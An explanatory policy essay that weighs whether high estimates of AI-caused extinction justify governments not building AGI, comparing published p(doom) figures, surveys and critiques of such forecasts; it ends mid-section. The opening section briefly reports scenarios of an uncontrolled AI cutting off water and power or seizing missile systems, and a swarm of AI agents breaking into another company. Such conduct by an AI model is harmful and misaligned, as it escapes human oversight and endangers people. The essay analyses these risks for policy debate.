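# Does a high probability of AI extinction justify not building AGI?

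## The argument for not building AGI, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. The leading AI companies openly aim to build it. Some researchers, including some at those companies, believe AGI could lead to human extinction, and some of them conclude that governments should not build it or let companies build it. Other people agree about the danger but still want their own country to press on, because they expect a rival to build AGI anyway.

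### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many authors expect it soon after AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, sets out the reasons in its position statement *The Problem* (2024). Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. An AI that can do AI research can also improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier. As a precedent for rapid progress, MIRI cites the game of Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

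The argument depends heavily on this step from AGI to superintelligence, because the warnings of extinction are mostly about superintelligence. Someone who expected AI to stay at the level of a good human scientist for decades could accept those warnings in full without seeing them as a reason to forbid AGI.

American official usage has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he told a summit in November that the United States leads the world in superintelligence. He was referring to the AI that exists now.

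Extinction means the death of all humans, and extinction risk is the probability that AI causes it. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not everyone dies. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* collects accounts of how an AI beyond human control might cut off water and power or take over missile-launch systems, though such an AI might also do no such harm. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who wrote in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, could be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Public warnings often combine extinction with other outcomes. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which would have a higher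 probability than extinction alone.

Restraint here means a government's decision not to build AGI and not to let firms under its jurisdiction build it, either temporarily or permanently. A moratorium is restraint that several states adopt under an agreement. A government that only makes its companies go slower has not adopted restraint in this sense. The heads of the AI companies have mostly asked for this kind of slowdown.

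### How the question became a public one

The question reached national politics in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling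 for slower development, citing AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, backed him. Trump refused any slowdown. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), then posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

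Little in Coxon's argument was new. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to say much the same, and a similar resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the stronger response to Coxon to timing. By September most Americans already opposed new data centers near their homes, and a public angry at the industry was ready to listen. He also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the argument.

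His testimony is better evidence. Critics have long accused AI companies of warning about their products in order to advertise their power and to invite regulation that would keep out newcomers. Coxon told reporters that he left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Yet he also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor; he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports both statements. Coxon told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

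He established that people inside the laboratories hold these fears sincerely, but not that the fears are correct. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* summarizes a Washington Post editorial which objected that working on AI gives nobody special knowledge of machines that do not yet exist. That objection is fair, but insiders do see models months before the public does, which was Axios's reason for taking them seriously.

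Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban it. In a survey of 2,140 American adults later that month, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, but we can't infer from this how many of them would want it stopped.

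The main change by early December was in Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this makes a law more likely after a long stall. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders renewed their calls for limits on 30 November, and Sanders argued for his ban on the Senate floor two days later. Trump has not changed his position. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he rejected "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation. The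 difference matters because if he objects only to globalist regulation, he could still sign a domestic law.

### A government's choice and a firm's

A government can build AGI itself, permit firms to build it, or do neither. Whichever it chooses, it can also try to stop others by agreement, pressure or force. The United States currently permits firms to build AGI under voluntary safety standards while it tries to slow China. In November, it moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips.

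A firm can do much less, because it can stop its own work but not its competitors'. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Coxon said his former colleagues understand the stakes and race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. But every firm can use this reasoning, and Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate called it a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk".

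A government can relieve the competitive pressure on its firms to keep building, because its law binds them all at once and none would lose its place to a domestic rival. This is presumably why more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government, rather than their employers, to support tools for pacing development. But governments face the same pressure from each other. A government cannot legislate for foreign states, and "someone else will build it" is a stronger excuse for a president than for a chief executive, because no higher authority could impose a rule on every country.

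The two also ought to count different things. A firm collects the revenue from AGI but would bear only a small part of the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but Anthropic would be judging that question itself, and it had sold shares to the public about two weeks earlier. Coxon complained that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His objection is to who decides. A government would have more right to launch the same gamble, but the odds would be the same.

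### The argument in four premises

The case for restraint, put as an argument addressed to a government, runs as follows.

1. Building AGI carries a high probability of human extinction.
2. At that probability, the expected harm of AGI exceeds its expected benefit.
3. If the government refrains, the probability of extinction falls.
4. Some available alternative to building is, all things considered, no worse than building.

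Therefore the government should refrain.

The probability in the opening premise is a conditional risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe given a stated choice, such as building AGI now with present methods. MIRI makes the condition explicit when it says it expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully developers train a system and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a good point, but it doesn't refute the premise for any government whose developers would use present methods.

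Weighing harm against benefit requires expected values, which are calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The comparison is between a world in which someone builds AGI and a world in which nobody does. No single government can choose between those worlds, so the argument requires its last two premises. One concerns how a government's own restraint would affect the risk. The other covers everything besides extinction that a government cares about, including war, foreign domination and the cures that AGI might have found. The alternative to building might be restraint alone, a moratorium, or restraint combined with measures against a rival.

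An example with invented numbers shows how the argument can fail. Suppose a world with AGI under the home government's lead is worth 100 if humanity survives, a world without AGI is worth 90, and extinction is worth 0.

| What happens | Extinction risk | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0% | 90 | 90 |
| The government builds AGI | 20% | 100 | 80 |
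| It refrains; a rival builds an equally dangerous and equally beneficial AGI | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| It refrains; a more careful rival builds AGI and dominates it | 10% | 50 | 45 |

In this example, building AGI has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing 90. The expected gain is 8 points and the expected loss is 18, so the risk is high and the harm outweighs the benefit.

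If a rival will build the same kind of system on the same date whatever the government does, refraining leaves the extinction risk at 20 per cent and the expected value at 80. Even the slightest disadvantage from falling behind would then make building the better choice.

Suppose instead that the rival is more careful, so that refraining halves the risk of extinction, but that the rival would use AGI to rule everyone else. Building then has an expected value of 80, and refraining has an expected value of 45. If the government has no other option, it does better by building, even though refraining makes extinction less likely.

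Most of the public dispute fits on this list. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times reject the high probability because they think even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Trump disputes the balance of harm and benefit when he says AI is "going to be more good than bad". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) gives competition with China as his main reason for refusing one, which is a claim about how bad the alternatives are. Sanders told the Senate that he would rather be "safe than sorry", which settles the matter only if refraining is the safe course. His bill accordingly also urges the United States to seek international agreements.

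Amodei disputes all four premises. He calls stopping "infeasible", which implies that a government's attempt would not lower the risk. He also considers it undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this could be done safely. His other reasons would still apply then, including the one about authoritarian states, so even for Amodei there is some level of risk at which the prospect of those states building AI first no longer justifies building it.

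## How high the estimates of extinction are, and what each one measures

Published estimates of extinction risk run from well under 1 per cent to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different things under the same name. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom), the informal name for such an estimate, as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. This definition includes no date and no assumption about what governments and companies do in the meantime.

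Reporters easily misstate the period an estimate covers. In a post of 9 September 2026, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction "within the next decade", meaning by September 2036, at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) both moved the deadline to 2030, which puts ten years of risk into about four. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2032 could accept Hubinger's estimate but reject the 2030 version.

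### From near certainty to one in ten

The highest estimates come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky declines to put a percentage on this, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The claim is conditional and has no date, so a person could accept it and still think extinction unlikely if they expected nobody to build such a system.

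Soares has also given an estimate that doesn't assume superintelligence will be built. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports that when an interviewer asked him in October 2026 whether humans might not be around in ten years, he answered "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". This is compatible with near certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone, because the remaining probability would then be mostly the chance that nobody builds it within ten years.

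David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who now runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, in September 2026 put the chance that everyone dies because of superintelligence at about 50 per cent. He attributed most of that risk to what people do in the next few to ten years, though the deaths could come later. *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, the Ukrainian site Glavred's summary of a report in the *Express*, gives this estimate and explains that his answer some years ago was "10 to 90 per cent", because he did not trust himself to be more exact within that range. He later decided that the honest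 thing was to take the middle. His 50 per cent therefore mostly reflects ignorance, and he does not expect his estimate to leave the 10 to 90 per cent range before humanity has either survived or died.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference in Delhi in October that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* quotes him adding, "It depends on what we do next". He also said he was describing what would happen if developers kept creating AI as they do now. It is unclear whether one in three is his forecast, allowing for some chance that people change course, or the risk if they do not.

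Several well-known people put the chance of extinction at about one in ten. Hubinger's estimate is his own and not Anthropic's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and he considers the risk from present models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, which he finds absurdly high, in a series of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Palisade admits that it approached its own contacts and that mostly people with something to say agreed to talk, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews therefore cannot show what a typical employee thinks.

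Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in the week of Hubinger's post that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". His wording is weaker than Hubinger's "I personally think", and he added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. MIRI quotes him giving 10 per cent over twenty years, and saying in April 2024 that "the existential threat" was above 50 per cent. These figures may not contradict each other, because "existential" often includes a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, but anyone citing "Hinton's estimate" needs to specify which one they mean.

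Dario Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent is for a civilizational catastrophe, though IBTimes Australia puts it beside these figures and calls them different numbers on the same claim. Some or even most people might survive such a catastrophe, so his figure for extinction alone could be well under 10 per cent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a different event, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents this as support for the extinction warning. It does offer some support, but humans could lose control of AI and survive.

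### The low estimates

The lowest estimates come from superforecasters, people with a better than average record of predicting events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent, a figure The Irish Times cites. The AI specialists in the same tournament put it near 3 per cent, which is the figure in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

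The superforecasters and Hubinger were both estimating extinction, so differences of definition cannot explain the gap between them. His figure is at least 26 times theirs, even though it covers a period about a seventh as long. But the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and some may have changed their minds since.

Even within one group, estimates vary widely with the event being forecast. The same superforecasters gave 2.1 per cent for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the population, more than five times their figure for extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a newer project that uses automated forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Their figure for extinction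 would have to be lower still, because extinction includes the death of a billion people. In 2023, however, a group of nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who doubts that anyone can predict such things, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Most other skeptics decline to give a figure. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, dismisses the percentages as gut feelings.

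The AI researcher Toby Walsh also gives no number, but The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarizes his reasoning. He thinks stories in which an AI converts all matter into paperclips rest on confusing intelligence with power, since the AI would run into planning rules, lawsuits and public anger long before it finished. Viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and Covid-19 killed under 1 per cent of humanity. A nuclear war that AI helped to start could kill about half of humanity. He finds it most plausible that job losses, misinformation and polarization would slowly wear society down.

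These points are strongest against an AI not far above human ability. Planning rules would hardly restrain the kind of system MIRI warns about. Walsh concedes that the hardest scenario to answer is a superintelligence using a method humans cannot foresee. He replies that superintelligence still seems some way off, which is a reason to expect no extinction soon but not a reason to think that building superintelligence would be safe.

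### What surveys of researchers found

The largest surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 round had a sample of 2,778 AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of these, 1,321 answered a general question about how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with answers ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

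AI Impacts asked another group of the same researchers how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more probable. The event is narrower because AI could also destroy humanity in other ways, such as a terrorist using it to design a virus. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered each question. The second wording probably raised estimates by supplying a mechanism, since people find an outcome more likely once they can picture how it would come about. Depending on the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

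Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects more broadly that asking about extinction in this way is slanted toward alarm. Another AI Impacts question partly answers this objection. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces its wording. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The good outcomes are listed first, yet the median probability given to the worst one in 2022 was still 5 per cent.

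The newest round appeared in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungarian, describes the method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

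The median doubled in fourteen months while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their minds. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred respondents had written 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10 again. It would therefore be misleading to say that researchers' fear of extinction has doubled. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

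The wording affected their forecasts of progress even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to it being possible to automate every occupation until 2098. A respondent's estimate of extinction from further progress in AI depends on some such date, and it is not obvious which of the two they had in mind.

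Ten per cent has become a fairly common answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers put the general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the answers were also about 10%. The models learned from text that discusses these surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Other panels have considered larger or smaller disasters. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and forecasters about AI causing the deaths of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Bloomberg regards this panel as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Insider.gr reports that Bloomberg's own answer was probably not, but with worryingly high odds. Even a precise figure from the panel's question would be only an upper limit on extinction risk.

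*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much wider definition of catastrophe. It reports a study that MIT researchers ran with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than some single hurricanes have cost. Quoting this result next to Hubinger's would make it seem that 272 experts agree with him, but they were answering a largely different question.

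| Who | When | Event | Period | Stated condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies | None | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certain; no percentage |
| Soares | October 2026 | Humans are gone | 10 years | None | Over 50% |
| Irving | September 2026 | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | None for the deaths | None | About 50% |
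| Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Unclear | One in three |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 10% |
| MIT's panel | Late 2025 | A million deaths or $100 billion lost, among others | 5 years | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
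| Automated forecasters | 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | None | Under 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |

### Why the overall figure is the wrong one for a decision

Most of these estimates have no stated condition. Each is an overall risk, in which the speaker has taken everything into account, including whether anyone will build AGI and whether governments will step in. A government deciding whether to step in cannot use a number that already includes a guess about its decision.

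The arithmetic is simple if we assume that AI cannot cause extinction unless someone builds AGI. The overall risk is then the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the risk given that someone does. A person who puts the first at 80 per cent and the second at 50 per cent has an overall estimate of 40 per cent:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Suppose a government would accept any risk of extinction below 45 per cent, an absurdly high limit used only for illustration. An adviser reports the overall estimate of 40 per cent, so the government decides to build AGI. But the risk if AGI is built is 50 per cent, which is over the limit. The overall estimate was lower only because it included a one-in-five chance that nobody would build AGI, and the government's decision removes that chance.

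The error grows as people become more confident that governments will act. Someone might think that AGI would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but expect governments to prevent it nine times out of ten. Her overall estimate is 5 per cent, so in a survey she would look like a mild skeptic, although she thinks AGI is as dangerous as Irving thinks superintelligence is. Commenters on Hanania's article raised this objection, pointing out that some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect regulation. It would be a mistake to cite their forecasts as a reason not to regulate, because a government that relaxed in response would make the forecasts wrong.

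Some evidence suggests that the condition affects people's answers. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question that included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Other differences between the surveys may explain most of that gap. People who attend such an event are probably worried already, and the audience chose from ranges of percentages, while the researchers wrote in a number. A fair test would give both versions of the question to the same kind of respondent.

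MIT's study comes closer to what a government needs because it compares two courses of action, which an overall p(doom) cannot do. Experts judged each risk first under business as usual, and then assuming that people had adopted cost-effective measures against it. Every risk was lower with the measures, and the number of risks above 10 per cent fell from 18 to five. The study covers broad catastrophes and ordinary safeguards, so its results don't directly measure the risk of extinction or the effect of refusing to build AGI.

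Even an estimate of the risk if someone builds AGI is an average over different ways of building it. A figure of 50 per cent could come from a 70 per cent risk if developers build it soon with present methods and a 30 per cent risk if they build it much later with better ones, if both are equally likely. Grace argued in July 2026, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that people should therefore give their p(doom) for a particular route, such as scaling up language models. She thinks most people who state a p(doom) mean the risk on the current trajectory, and leave it vague whether that trajectory includes their own response to the danger. She compares them to a man who drives to a new job at 200 miles an hour because he sees a 10 per cent chance of dying on the way and a 30 per cent chance that the job will transform his life. He should instead compare driving at 200 miles an hour with driving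 at a normal speed.

One of Grace's readers replied that he saw no route equivalent to a normal speed. His p(doom) depends heavily on how he expects the leaders of AI companies to behave. He thinks that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, but that trying to pause would make a less responsible organization more likely to build superintelligence. So he and Grace could agree on the overall figure and still disagree about restraint.

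Such a disagreement can be large. In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Ben both tell their government that the overall risk of extinction is 40 per cent. Both also think there is an 80 per cent chance that the government will permit firms to build AGI.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if the government permits building | 48% | 40% |
| Extinction risk if it refrains | 8% | 40% |
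| Overall risk | 40% | 40% |

Anna puts the risk of extinction at 48 per cent if the government builds AGI and 8 per cent if it does not, so she thinks restraint would remove five-sixths of the danger. She also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the government will build it, which makes her overall figure 40 per cent. Ben's figure is also 40 per cent, but it is the same whatever the government does, because he expects a foreign rival to build an equally dangerous AGI. He thinks restraint would achieve nothing and might leave the country much worse off. Whether or not Ben is right about the rival, a government that asked them only for their p(doom) would get the same answer from both and would not learn that they disagree about restraint.

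To advise it properly, Anna and Ben would each have to estimate both the risk if it permits building and the risk if it refrains. Yudkowsky and Soares give something like the first estimate when they say what would follow from building with present methods. None of the individual researchers' estimates in the earlier table gives the second.

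## Whether a government may act on disputed probabilities

A government that asked experts how likely AGI is to kill everyone could hear anything from 1 per cent to 95 per cent. Some critics think it should therefore disregard all the estimates. Their opponents reply that it can't, because a government that lets companies build AGI is also assuming something about the danger.

### The case against using the estimates

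In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that anyone can produce a probability. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence. A forecaster could support a probability by counting similar past events, reasoning from an accepted theory, or pointing to a good record of earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do any of these for extinction by AI.

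Insurers predict a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. Forecasters of AI risk have looked for comparisons in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of smaller impacts they have observed. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. In the nearest attempts, they guess how much computation the human brain performs and assume that AGI would need about as much. These estimates don't show whether humans could control AGI.

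The remaining basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's record, but someone who predicts elections well hasn't shown any skill at predicting alien landings, and extinction by AI is just as unlike the events on which forecasters have built their reputations. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical problem. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. G would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet their overall scores would barely differ, because G errs only on the rarest events and by less than one percentage point each time. If ε is G's minimum, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under one standard scoring method, the logarithmic rule, and as 1/ε⁶ under another, the Brier rule. With ε at 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts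 under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

This calculation proves less than it seems to because it compares overall scores. If we checked only G's forecasts of 1 per cent, about half as many would come true as should, and a few thousand such forecasts would expose the error. The number of forecasts needed also falls quickly as the minimum rises, and for a forecaster who never goes below 10 per cent, 1/ε⁴ is only ten thousand. Since much of the dispute is about estimates near 10 per cent, the lack of comparable events is the more serious problem.

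The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put extinction at 0.38 per cent shows how little the available evidence settles. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' answers still ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. When Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons, they found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to study it, and because in some circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment to the cause.

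Their conclusion also depends on the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops a company from releasing a model must be able to explain why to the people who lose by it, and she can't do that by citing a forecaster's hunch. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, so they deliberately leave aside ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, because they expect such restrictions to make extinction more likely.

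Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since developed this argument into a general view of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and argues that keeping control of it does not require drastic policies. They restated the view that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and planned a book on it for 2027.

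Other critics would study particular dangers instead of estimating an overall probability, as Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, considers the fear that AI will help someone design a virus that kills everyone. The direct hazard is the virus, and better public health institutions would protect people whether or not its designer used AI. This is good advice for dangers that people can name, but it offers less protection against a superintelligence using a method that nobody foresaw.

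### Risk and uncertainty

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that extinction by AI involves kinds of uncertainty that models of it leave out. He starts from a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity has four chances to survive and is destroyed only if all four fail. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If they don't, humanity might ban the research. Without an effective ban, the AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity. If its goals are dangerous, people might still detect and disable it.

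Someone with no idea how likely each of these is might give each a 50 per cent chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi objects that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has safe goals. Once alignment has failed, half the possible ways of overseeing AI have failed with it. Oversight then has a 75 per cent chance of failing, and the total rises to 9.4 per cent. (He calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is a half.)

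He can lower the total just as easily. The list of four may be incomplete, so suppose there are four more ways to survive that nobody has thought of, each also with a 50 per cent chance. The probability of extinction then falls to 0.39 per cent, which is 24 times lower than 9.4 per cent, although both figures come from someone who has no idea how well any safeguard would work. Unknown connections between the safeguards could raise the total again. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible number, or even range, without some assumption about what the list leaves out.

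He also describes how restraint could backfire. If governments try to ban powerful AI and fail, research may lose its funding while someone builds the AI anyway, and humans would then be less able to control it. A government therefore can't assume that restraint is safe, but it could reduce this danger by continuing to pay for safety research during a ban.

If ignorance is the main difficulty, advisers could at least report how much they don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures for this, called Belief and Plausibility. Suppose a die has three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. An estimate based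 only on the visible faces would be 1/3, and someone who heard only that number would not learn that half the die is unknown.

An adviser who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent might have plenty of evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe and three quarters against. Or she might have almost none, with 0.1 per cent of her confidence in catastrophe, 0.3 per cent in safety and 99.6 per cent unassigned. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

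A government would learn more from the answers than from p(doom), but it would still have to decide what to do about the part that nobody knows. For the second adviser, the Belief in catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and its Plausibility is 99.7 per cent. A government would probably build AGI if it looked only at the Belief, but it would refrain if it looked only at the Plausibility.

### Why a government cannot set the estimates aside

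One reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high.

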